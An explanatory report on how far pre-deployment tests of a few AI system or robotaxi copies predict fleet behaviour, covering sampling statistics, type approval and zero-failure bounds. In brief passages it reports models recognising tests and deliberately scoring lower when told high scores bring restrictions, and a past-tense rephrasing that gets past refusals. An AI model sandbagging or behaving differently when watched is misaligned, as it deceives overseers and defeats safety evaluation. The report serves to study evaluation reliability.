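# How well pre-deployment tests of a few AI system copies predict real-world fleet behaviour

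## What a pre-deployment test samples

Pre-deployment testing means trying out an AI system before its makers release it for general use. Makers cannot test a system in every setting where people will use it, so they run a few copies under a limited range of conditions and infer from the results how thousands or millions of copies will behave after release. This inference matters for driverless cars, warehouse robots and chatbots, and people who test weapons and medicines were making it long before these existed.

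Suppose a company tests 20 driverless taxis in one city for 180 days, from April to September, with each car covering 150 miles a day (the figures are illustrative). The cars drive 540,000 miles in all, and 27 times a car stops in the road and needs help from a remote operator. The company then puts 3,000 cars into service across ten cities. At the same daily mileage per car, they cover the test's total distance in about 29 hours.

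The jump in scale from test to deployment is even larger for chatbots. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If each person typed just one prompt a week, that would be at least 140,000 times as many prompts as in a 5,000-prompt test.

Every taxi runs the same neural network, a program that learns from examples. Its *weights* are the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and the company duplicates them as it would a file. A *copy* is one running instance of the system, in a vehicle, a robot or a computer process. A *unit* is one physical machine under test, with its own cameras, brakes, wiring and copy of the software. The *fleet* is all the copies in use at one time.

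A *version* is one fixed combination of weights, surrounding software and settings. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A high score for the model alone does not establish how well the product will perform. According to *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, a model with strong benchmark results may still fail once a company connects it to its own data, filters and multi-step workflows.

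*Context* means the conditions a copy meets: place, weather, user, task, instructions, tools and length of run. *Exposure* is the amount of use a failure count covers, measured in miles, hours, conversations or model responses. The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. In the taxi test, 27 stops in 540,000 miles give an estimated rate of one per 20,000 miles.

### What differs between the test and the fleet

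That estimate comes from sampling several things at once, most obviously the units. Twenty cars represent 3,000, and no two have quite the same camera alignment or brake wear. This variation nearly disappears for a chatbot, since one server process is much like the next.

Contexts are another matter. A fleet's average failure rate is a weighted sum over contexts:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Here each r is the failure rate in one context and each w is the share of use that falls in it. The failure rate on a test is the same kind of sum, but with the test's shares in place of the fleet's. The two sums can differ greatly. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. On a test with 95% American questions and 5% Ethiopian questions, the models would get about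 24% wrong. If the public asked the two kinds equally often, the same models would get about 55% wrong.

Singapore AISI advises evaluators to list the categories and variations of use in advance and draw test cases from each, matching the prompt formats and kinds of user the product will encounter. For a medical documentation system, that means having it summarise consultations between clinicians and patients rather than answer multiple-choice questions. This sensible advice covers only the contexts that someone thought to list, so the test omits any other context, however common it is in use.

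A test also covers only one period of time, and the taxi company's test included no snow. Some AI systems keep a memory of earlier sessions, and Singapore AISI recommends reproducing that history in the test. The institute also expects behaviour to shift after release, as connected services and users' habits change. Bengio and colleagues list reliance on outdated information as a fault that may appear only in real use.

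Test results also depend on chance, because a language model typically picks each piece of its answer by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. If a prompt produces a faulty answer in one run out of 50, an evaluator who tries it once will miss the fault 98% of the time.

The size of a test is therefore hard to describe with a single number. The taxi company's test covered half a million miles, but it used only 20 cars in one city and included no winter driving.

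### Defects in a part and defects in the design

If a supplier's soldering fault affects one camera in 500 and each taxi has one such camera, the chance that at least one of the 20 test cars has a bad camera is about 4%. Among the 3,000 cars in the fleet, about six will have one. Testing more cars helps here, since with 500 cars the chance rises to 63%. Manufacturers have long relied on this logic when they test samples from a production line.

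Now suppose the network mistakes a tram with its doors open for a parked lorry, and drives past while passengers step down. All 3,000 cars have this defect, and so does every test car, whether there are 20 or just one. The test can expose it only if a test car meets a tram, so in a city without trams, 20 cars are no more likely to find it than one. The same applies to flaws in shared software, maps and settings.

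Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. This argument rests mostly on how the industry has built its products. In the same report, they describe the evidence from deployed systems on correlated failures among AI agents that share a base model as limited. Systems that share a defect also need not all fail at the same time. For example, 3,000 taxis may all misread trams, but only the few that meet one on a given day go wrong.

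The two faults also need different repairs. The company can replace six cameras without changing the other cars. It can correct the tram error in every car with one update, but the update creates a new version, so the old test results no longer describe the system in use.

### Three things one may want to predict

People who ask whether a test "predicts" fleet behaviour may want to know the fleet's average failure rate, whether a rare, severe failure will happen at all, or how many copies will fail at the same time. A test can predict the average failure rate well without answering the other two questions.

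The manager of a 1,000-room hotel is thinking of buying electronic locks, so she tests ten of them for 30 days. Guests open each door about ten times a day, and the locks misread the card in 30 of the 3,000 openings. The failure rate is 1%, give or take about a third of a percentage point if the misreads are independent of one another. This test is enough to estimate the average number of misreads across the hotel. With locks on all the doors, she should expect roughly 100 a day, and she can staff the front desk for that.

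But suppose the lock also jams and traps the guest inside once in every ten million openings. Her trial had a 0.03% chance of including such a jam. The full hotel's locks are opened 3.65 million times a year, so the chance of at least one jam in a year is about 31%. A lock that never jams would almost certainly have given her the same trial results.

Suppose, too, that the lock's internal clock cannot handle 29 February, and on that date all 1,000 locks refuse every card. Over a four-year cycle this raises the failure rate from 1% to about 1.07%, well inside the trial's margin of error, so the manager's estimate of the average is still good. The leap-day failure is what engineers call a *common-cause failure*, in which many copies fail because of one shared defect, trigger or resource.

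The taxi company faces the same three problems. It needs the average to decide how many remote operators to hire. A regulator deciding whether to allow the cars near schools will care more about a severe event that did not occur in the test. A fire service will want to know whether hundreds of cars might block the streets in the same hour.

### What the International AI Safety Report found

The broadest recent review of how well such tests work for AI is by Bengio and colleagues, who drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

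Pre-deployment tests tend to overstate how useful an AI system will be in practice. In one study, an AI agent wrote working code, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. It is less clear whether tests overstate or understate risk. For example, this remains unknown for current evaluations of chemical and biological dangers.

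Many tests measure the wrong thing. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut, or because the question was in its training data. Most developers neither track nor disclose this overlap. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, gives two ways a gap can arise between test results and real-world performance: the results are inflated in this way, or the test settings differ from real use. Cleaner questions would fix the inflated results but would not make the settings more realistic.

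In one study in the review, researchers fine-tuned language models (gave them further training) to sound warm or empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues take this to imply that some harms surface only during deployment. That may be a little strong, because the researchers measured the errors, so a better choice of test could presumably have caught them before release. A medical study in the same review gives more direct evidence about deployment. Models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

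No list of tests can cover every way a system might fail. For example, a model trained to refuse a harmful request may comply when a user rephrases the request in the past tense. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk may not be low even when testers find nothing, because testers with limited access or resources often miss bugs.

Some AI models can distinguish a test from real use, whereas a hotel lock works the same way whether the manager or a guest holds the card. This ability is known as *evaluation awareness*, and Bengio and colleagues report that it became more common during 2025. In some experiments, models also scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. If behaviour depends on whether the model detects a test, a larger batch of recognisable test prompts gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves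 under test, not of how it behaves in real use.

The review shows that the gap appears across very different kinds of test, but it gives no figure for the size of the gap in any particular system and relies on studies published before December 2025. Singapore AISI, whose guide is largely about making tests more realistic, still regards monitoring after release as essential.

### Four views of what a test can establish

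There are four competing views on how much a developer can learn about an AI system before release. The first is that copies of a single version are so alike that a thorough test of one copy is a test of them all. The second is that a short test without failures is weak evidence of safety, however alike the copies are, because severe failures are too rare to show up in it. The third is that only realistic use reveals what a system does. The fourth is that release is part of the test, so the developer should start with a few users or places, watch what happens, and expand the system's use as evidence accumulates.

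A person can hold more than one of these views. The taxi company might believe that its 20 cars are interchangeable and also that a summer in one city taught it little about driving on ice. But the views lead to different decisions about when to release, and evidence on four questions could help in choosing between them. Can anyone forecast rare failures from a small sample, perhaps from near misses or from how close a model came to a bad answer? Can developers reproduce the conditions of deployment before release, even for a model that may recognise a test? What problems did robotaxi fleets have on the road that their trials had missed? Do copies with the same weights fail together, or mostly one at a time?

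## The case that testing one copy tests them all

When a company deploys a language model, it loads the same weights onto every server. If one copy quotes the wrong refund in 3% of its answers to a particular request, any other copy given that request in the same context will also be wrong 3% of the time. Two copies may answer the same customer differently, but so may a single copy asked twice. Testing a second copy therefore samples from the same probabilities as running the first copy again.

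The argument requires the weights to stay the same after the test, and at present they mostly do. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and releases it. Conversations with users do not change the weights, so evaluators test the same model that the developer intends to ship. Their results stay valid at least until the next update.

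The claim applies only to copies in the same context and leaves open how many contexts a test should include, so testing may still be hard. But a defect in one copy's weights, like the taxis' tram error, is in every copy. Car makers recall a whole fleet over one software fault for the same reason.

### Type approval

Car regulators have long relied on a similar inference. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), an approval authority certifies a *type* of vehicle, a group of vehicles that share certain listed features. Test laboratories examine vehicles that are "representative of the type to be approved", and the approval then covers the others. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency explains in *European Community Whole Vehicle Type Approval (ECWVTA)* that this is done because testing every vehicle is not practical. The manufacturer issues a certificate with each car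 it builds, stating that the car conforms to the approved type.

Besides the test, approval requires the authority to verify the manufacturer's arrangements for keeping production in line with the tested vehicle. Afterwards, the authority must keep checking samples from the manufacturer's premises, at least once every three years if no other law sets a frequency, and it may withdraw the approval if production no longer matches that vehicle. The manufacturer must also report any change to the details on file, and the authority decides whether the change requires new tests or a new approval.

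This scheme should suit software better than brakes, because a company can check bit by bit whether the weights on every server match the tested file, while no two brake discs are identical.

But a type approval certifies that a vehicle meets set requirements in specified tests. It does not estimate how often the fleet will fail in use. Even if a type meets every requirement, the authority must refuse approval if it still presents a serious safety risk. Approval of an ordinary car can also rely on a human driver to handle unusual situations, whereas in an automated vehicle the driving system is part of the product being approved.

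The rules for automated driving therefore require more than a test. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) keeps the idea of a type and adds an identification number for the software. It also requires documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime, and reports of data from use. Japan's representative told the UN's vehicle-rules forum that a draft United Nations regulation relies more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers would have to monitor and report performance continuously after deployment, according to UN News (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

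The official precedent supports applying one unit's test results to every unit of the same type, provided that someone keeps checking production. It gives much less support for applying test-track results to the whole range of real use.

### The value of another copy

The case for testing one copy also has a mathematical side. A tester runs each of m copies n times in each of k contexts and averages the scores. Ignoring interactions between copies and contexts, the variance of that average is:

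copy variance/m + context variance/k + run variance/(mkn)

Copy variance measures how much average scores differ between copies, and context variance measures how much they differ between contexts. Run variance measures how much scores vary when one copy repeats the same task in the same context. The standard error is the square root of the total, and is roughly the typical distance between the test's estimate and the true average.

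As an example, a chatbot that handles refund requests might score 1 for each request it resolves and 0 otherwise. Its copies are identical, so the copy variance is 0. In this example, the context variance is 0.04, so success rates for different kinds of request have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the run variance is 0.16. These figures fit a chatbot that resolves about 72% of requests. The table gives the standard error for three ways of testing the chatbot, and what it would be if the copies differed.

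| Test | Conversations | Standard error if copy variance is 0 | Standard error if copy variance is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, 10 contexts, 10 runs in each | 100 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| Ten copies, the same 10 contexts, 10 runs in each | 1,000 | 0.064 | 0.072 |
| One copy, 100 contexts, one run in each | 100 | 0.045 | 0.110 |

If the copies are identical, testing ten instead of one takes ten times the work and cuts the standard error only from 0.075 to 0.064. Spreading the original 100 conversations over 100 kinds of request instead of ten cuts it to 0.045. With ten kinds of request, even a million copies could not bring the standard error below 0.063, because the variance due to kind of request stays at 0.04/10 however many copies are tested.

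Researchers in educational testing developed this kind of accounting, called generalizability theory, to measure how much an exam score depends on the questions and the marker as well as the pupil. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) applies it to automated essay marking and cites 1972 work by Cronbach and colleagues. For language models, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) derives the one-copy version of the formula, with coding problems as the contexts. The formula implies that repeating runs helps only up to a limit. In the chatbot example, unlimited runs on ten kinds of request are no more informative than a single run on each of 50 kinds.

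The ceiling can be much lower in practice. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each item ten times. The judgements were so strongly correlated that treating them as independent understated the standard error by a factor of about 2.7 in the median case. In that case, ten judgements carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

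The formula assumes that the test's contexts are a random sample of those the fleet will meet. The taxi company tested in only one city, in summer, so the formula doesn't estimate the error from leaving out winter. It also omits interactions, such as a badly aimed camera that causes trouble only at dusk. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, includes interaction terms so that auditors can work out whether they need more repetitions, more models or both.

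The biggest assumption is that the variance between copies is zero. If copies differed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (a variance of 0.01), ten copies in ten contexts would be a better test than one copy in 100 contexts, as the table's last column shows. The two tests are equally good when the standard deviation is about five points. Whether adding contexts helps more than adding copies therefore depends on how alike the copies in a real fleet are.

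### Same weights, different service

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a good place to check because many companies serve the same ones. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared such services in the last quarter of 2025. Of the 29 providers sampled, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Providers of the same model differed in speed, maximum input length and error handling. When the researchers modelled sending requests for DeepSeek-V3.2 to faster providers, average output speed was about 90% higher than on the developer's own service.

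An application that stops waiting after ten seconds, or needs to read a 200-page contract, may work with one provider and fail with another. But these are differences in service, and Li and colleagues caution that their data do not show whether providers' answers are equally good. The researchers also work for the company behind AI Ping, the routing service that supplied the data, and the providers' customers were not a random sample.

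One reason quality might differ is *quantisation*, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory and computing time. The rounded weights differ slightly from those the developer tested. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about a French government site where people compare chatbots, warns that some providers may serve models at 8-bit precision or lower without saying so.

System instructions, the standing text an operator places before each conversation, also varied on the site. Open-weight models there initially ran without any, while proprietary models typically came with default ones, and one model, Chocolatine, needed custom instructions to perform comparably. The paper lists both quantisation and instructions as possible confounds when comparing models. That is a reason to record both in any test, but it does not show how much they affect answers.

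Vehicles and robots vary in more ways. A fleet may mix two generations of cameras and onboard computers, and the European Commission treats vehicles as different types if they differ in features that significantly influence the driving system. A developer can list and test each hardware generation, but calibration is harder to list because it varies slightly from car to car and shifts with use. If a camera points half a degree off and the software doesn't correct for it, a pedestrian 50 metres away will appear nearly half a metre to one side of their true position.

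### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in detail how copies of a model can behave differently once deployed. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three families of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and offers them both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. In early August 2025, users began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal feedback. By late August they were frequent enough that it opened an investigation, which found three overlapping faults in the serving infrastructure.

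Beginning on 5 August, the routing fault sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others, because once a user's first message reached the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, though it took about two more weeks to reach every platform.

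A bad configuration on the TPU servers caused the corruption fault, which began on 25 August. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to pieces of text that should almost never have appeared, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

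The compiler fault traces back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that models on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable next word with the randomness setting at zero. They added a workaround. The problem arose because some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so differences in rounding could make them rank different words first. In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), the engineers released rewritten code that dealt with the rounding and removed the workaround.

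That exposed another error that the workaround had been hiding. A shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and certain *batch sizes* (the number of requests the chips process together). The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Engineers confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. They also reversed it for Opus 3 on 12 September, after complaints consistent with the fault, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they could not reproduce the fault on that model. Anthropic did not publish the share of traffic affected by either the corruption fault or the compiler fault.

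The company had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms.

More test copies would not have helped much. When the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, three independent test sessions had about a 2.4% chance of including one on the wrong server. Raising that chance to 95% would have taken about 370 sessions, and the tester would still have had to recognise the worse answer. These faults also arose from changes to models already in use, so no pre-release test could have found them.

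A defender of the one-copy view can fairly reply that a version includes the surrounding software and settings, so a misconfigured server is not running the version that the company tested. This definition preserves the principle that copies of one version behave alike, but it also means that a company may not know how many versions it is running. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, which is close to what car regulators call checking conformity of production.

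### Memory and learning during use

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an assistant's memory of earlier sessions does not alter its weights. Memory is therefore part of the context, and someone can fix a harmful note by deleting it. Two copies with the same notes and prompt still have the same chance of a bad answer. But a new test account starts with an empty memory, while a long-standing user's assistant works in a context that no tester has seen.

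Learning during use would be a more serious problem for the one-copy view, because it would change the weights themselves. The Oxford article describes a hypothetical programming assistant, CodeBot, that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware. Some security professionals with a legitimate need then object to its refusals, and CodeBot gradually learns that an objection usually comes from someone it should help. After six months it refuses less often, though nobody has attacked it, and its weights are no longer the ones that were tested.

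Testing CodeBot more often might not solve this, since it could also learn from the tests. The article suggests setting a limit on how far a model may drift before someone must evaluate it again, and keeping detailed logs of what it has learned. CodeBot is hypothetical, and no measurements support the argument. According to the article, frontier models were not yet learning this way at scale as of January 2026.

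The effect on a fleet would depend on the design. If every user's corrections went into one shared set of weights, the copies would stay alike, but the version would change from day to day. If each household robot learned separately from its own family, the copy variance would start at zero and grow.

### What two or three units cannot measure

Developers of physical machines may have only two or three units to test, which is too few to estimate how much units vary. If unit averages follow a bell curve and a tester could measure each one exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between units would run from about half to about six times the value observed in three units. With two units, it would run from 0.45 to 32 times the observed value. With the taxi company's 20 cars, it would run from 0.76 to 1.46 times.

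Near-identical scores from three robots do not prove that all copies behave alike either. After a tester subtracts the scatter between runs, the estimated variance between copies may be negative. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which separates the effect of the model from that of the measuring method, sets such estimates to zero. It explains that a zero means the design could not distinguish the difference from noise, not that there was none.

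A test of three robots will also usually miss a manufacturing fault as rare as the taxis' bad solder joint.

The test also cannot estimate the effect of anything its units have in common, such as the production batch, chips and system instructions if all three robots share them. A developer who knows that the fleet will include old and new cameras can test one robot of each kind, but a gap between their scores might come from the cameras or from some other difference between those two machines. The developer would need to test several robots of each kind to tell. For a chatbot, one copy on each kind of chip may be enough.

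Some differences between copies arise only after the test. Lenses get scratched, assistants accumulate notes about their users, and engineers change the software on some servers before others. To measure these differences, a company has to keep sampling machines in service.

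## The case that a short test cannot show failures are rare

Even if every copy in a fleet behaves identically, a test can end without a failure simply because it was too short. This objection relies on the one-copy view, since a tester may add together the miles of 20 cars only if the cars share one failure rate. But even the combined miles can establish little about rare events.

Suppose a second taxi company tests 20 vehicles for 100 days, with each driving 150 miles a day. They cover 300,000 miles in total without a serious collision. Since nobody should conclude that the true rate is zero, it is more useful to ask how high it could be before a test with no serious collisions would be surprising.

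### The zero-failure bound

Call the failure rate r and the exposure T, so that the expected number of failures in the test is rT. If failures strike independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−rT). That chance is 5% when:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

A test with no failures would be even less likely at any higher rate, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/T. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

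For the second taxi company, the limit is 3 in 300,000, or one serious collision per 100,000 miles. The company then puts 4,000 vehicles into service at the same daily mileage per vehicle, and they drive 600,000 miles a day. Its test result is consistent with up to six serious collisions a day. The true number may be far lower, but to bring the limit down to one a day, the company would need 1.8 million test miles without a serious collision, which its 20 test vehicles would take 600 days to drive.

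Suppose the software has a defect that causes a collision once in a million miles. The chance that it shows up in the test is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%, so the company has roughly a three-in-four chance of passing the test despite the defect. In the full fleet, the defect would then cause a collision about every 40 hours on average.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a test this long would come out clean at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test. Much of the argument below is about whether anyone can justify a starting belief about the rate.

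### What the bound assumes

The calculation is valid only if the failure rate is constant, exposures are independent, the system version stays the same throughout, and the test and the fleet have the same mix of contexts. Real tests do not fully meet any of these conditions.

If the failure rate changes with time, one number cannot describe it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli point out that a tester would then have to estimate the rate separately for each point in a mission, which takes even more testing. If the 20 vehicles pass through the same junctions every morning in the same weather, their trips are not independent, and the hundredth trip through a junction adds less information than the first.

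Updates also reduce how much of the test counts. If the company changes the software on day 90, strictly only the last 30,000 miles describe the version it will release, and the limit rises to one collision in 10,000 miles. The company can't simply assume that the update was an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to gain high confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure.

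They also warn that a software failure rate holds only for a particular environment, and that nobody had a method for calculating reliability in one environment from tests in another. Suppose the taxis collide once in 5,000 miles on snow, and 2% of the fleet's miles are snowy. The fleet would then have more than two collisions a day on snow, and a summer test would not reveal them. Conversely, a company that deliberately tests on harder roads than its customers use will get a limit that is too pessimistic.

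### How much testing the classic arguments require

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about computers in aircraft, railways and power plants. For civil airliners, the usual requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. No single aircraft will fly that long, but the risk adds up across a fleet. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime.

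To find out how much testing could support such a figure, they imagined an observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of another t hours without one at:

t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, the second taxi company, with 300,000 failure-free miles, has an even chance of driving another 300,000 without failure, a distance its fleet covers in 12 hours.

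Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would expect to wait for one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so the expected wait with one unit on test is over a million years. Testing more units at once divides the wait by the number of units, but with 10,000 units it is still 114 years. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten of the expensive fault-tolerant systems they had in mind.

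Cars have a less demanding target. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates the mileage needed, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), by Zhao, Robu and colleagues, reports its main figures. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure bound, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. Twenty vehicles each driving 150 miles a day would need about 250 years.

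Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much more driving. For a car whose true fatality rate is 20% below the human rate, the RAND calculation puts the required distance at 4.97 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 fatal events and the automated cars about 43. Over a much shorter distance, chance variation could easily hide the difference.

| Calculation | What the test would show | Exposure needed |
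|---|---|---|
| Littlewood and Strigini, 1993 | An even chance of another billion hours without failure | 1 billion hours (30 billion miles at 30 mph) |
| Butler and Finelli, 1993 | The first failure of a system that fails once in 10 billion hours | 10 billion hours on average (300 billion miles at 30 mph) |
| Kalra and Paddock, 2016 | A fatality rate no worse than human drivers' | 275 million miles without a fatality |
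| Kalra and Paddock, 2016 | A fatality rate better than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 4.97 billion miles |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the mileages for the two 1993 papers were converted using an assumed speed and their targets are for aircraft-style systems.

Google once cited 1.4 million miles of road testing to the US Congress as evidence for its cars, about half of one percent of the 275 million. In the years since these calculations, robotaxi fleets have driven far more than test fleets could. But the public was in and around the cars, so those miles can inform a decision to keep or widen a service but came too late for the decision to start it.

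Chatbot developers can run thousands of conversations at once, an advantage that car makers lack. Butler and Finelli accepted that faster testing could make it practical to show that failures are rare in some systems. In their example, testing a system that receives ten inputs a second would take over a million years. If the system received only one input a month in use, and a tester could try each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough.

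Someone must also decide whether each test output is correct, which may take longer than producing it. To show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than one conversation in ten million, a developer needs about 30 million conversations with no dangerous advice. A person checking one a minute without a break would need 57 years. A program could grade them much faster, but the developer would have to know how often it misses a dangerous answer.

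### Trends and redundancy

Engineers have tried to show that failure rates are low with less testing by studying how software improves as they fix it. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the intervals between past failures and predicts the next interval.

Littlewood and Strigini estimated the reliability of a command-and-control system from its failures during testing. After the 40th failure, the estimated mean time to the next was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken about 22 times that long. After the 130th failure, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but total testing time was now about 71 times as long. The ratio grew because testers tend to find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures early, leaving those that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once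 in roughly 5,000 years of running. A tester is very unlikely to encounter a given fault of this kind, but 5,000 copies running continuously would encounter it about once a year.

Growth models can work well for frequent events. Zhao and colleagues fitted several to 528 disengagements, occasions when a human driver took over from the software, that Waymo reported over 51 months of testing. The models' predictions disagreed at first, but after a correction for past errors most converged, with a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Zhao and colleagues advise against using such models to decide whether a car is safe enough, because the latest software change may have broken the trend, and the predictions cannot reflect this until another failure occurs. Forecasting from near misses has a related problem, since it assumes a stable link between near misses and failures.

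Redundancy can make failures much rarer, but how much rarer depends on whether the redundant programs err independently. In an earlier conference paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli considered three separately written programs that run once a second and vote on each output. Each errs once in a million runs, a rate that a tester can check. If their errors are independent, two will err together about three times in a trillion runs, and the system will fail about once in 93 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in any given hour could be as high as about 1%.

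To establish that two programs fail independently, a tester would have to measure how often they fail together, which is as rare as the system failure itself. Experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite found that separately written programs improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every programming team.

### Starting from a prior belief

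Before a company puts a car on the road, it has simulated the car, inspected its design and perhaps verified some of its parts. An observer who starts with no opinion ignores this evidence, though it should affect the estimate of the car's failure rate. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor use it to set a *prior*, a probability for each possible failure rate before the test. The assessor then updates these probabilities using the test results.

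However, nobody can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate. Assessors often pick a convenient curve for the prior instead, and when the data contain few or no failures, the answer may depend heavily on that choice. *Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this problem because it requires only one or two beliefs from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design goal". It then reports the lowest confidence after the test that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

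Zhao and colleagues found that worst case for road testing. Let h be the human fatality rate, which the car must match, and g the lower rate that its designers were aiming for. The assessor has confidence θ that the car achieves g or better. After n miles without a fatality, the least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at g, and all the rest just above h. This second choice is the pessimistic one. Of all the rates that fail the standard, the one just above h is the most likely to survive a long test without a fatality. The resulting confidence that the car matches human drivers is approximately:

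θe^(−gn) / [θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−hn)]

Setting this equal to c, the confidence wanted, and solving for the mileage gives:

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (h − g)

Zhao and colleagues assumed a design goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers and required a final confidence of 95%. An assessor with 90% prior confidence in that goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles, 206 million fewer than the RAND figure. An assessor with 10% prior confidence needs 476 million, so a more cautious prior increases the mileage required. The 50% and 95% rows below come from the same formula.

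| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Fatality-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows that the reduction in test miles comes from the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who is already 95% sure that the car is far safer than a human driver needs no road test to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe. For an assessor who starts at 90%, the 69 million miles raise confidence by only five percentage points. The method requires fewer miles than the zero-failure bound only when prior confidence is above about 50%.

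A small test cannot cover even the reduced mileage, which would take the 20 vehicles 63 years to drive. A clean record over those 69 million miles would also do little to expose a mistaken prior, because a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of completing them without a fatality. If the assessor claims 90% confidence before the test when the evidence supports only 10%, the assessor will report 95% afterwards, when the figure should be 19%.

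A fatality also changes the number of miles required. In the comparison with 43 fatalities, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 79 billion miles to claim a fatality rate 20% below the human rate, about 16 times the RAND figure. Zhao and colleagues argue that the extra miles are needed to avoid optimistic assumptions in the prior.

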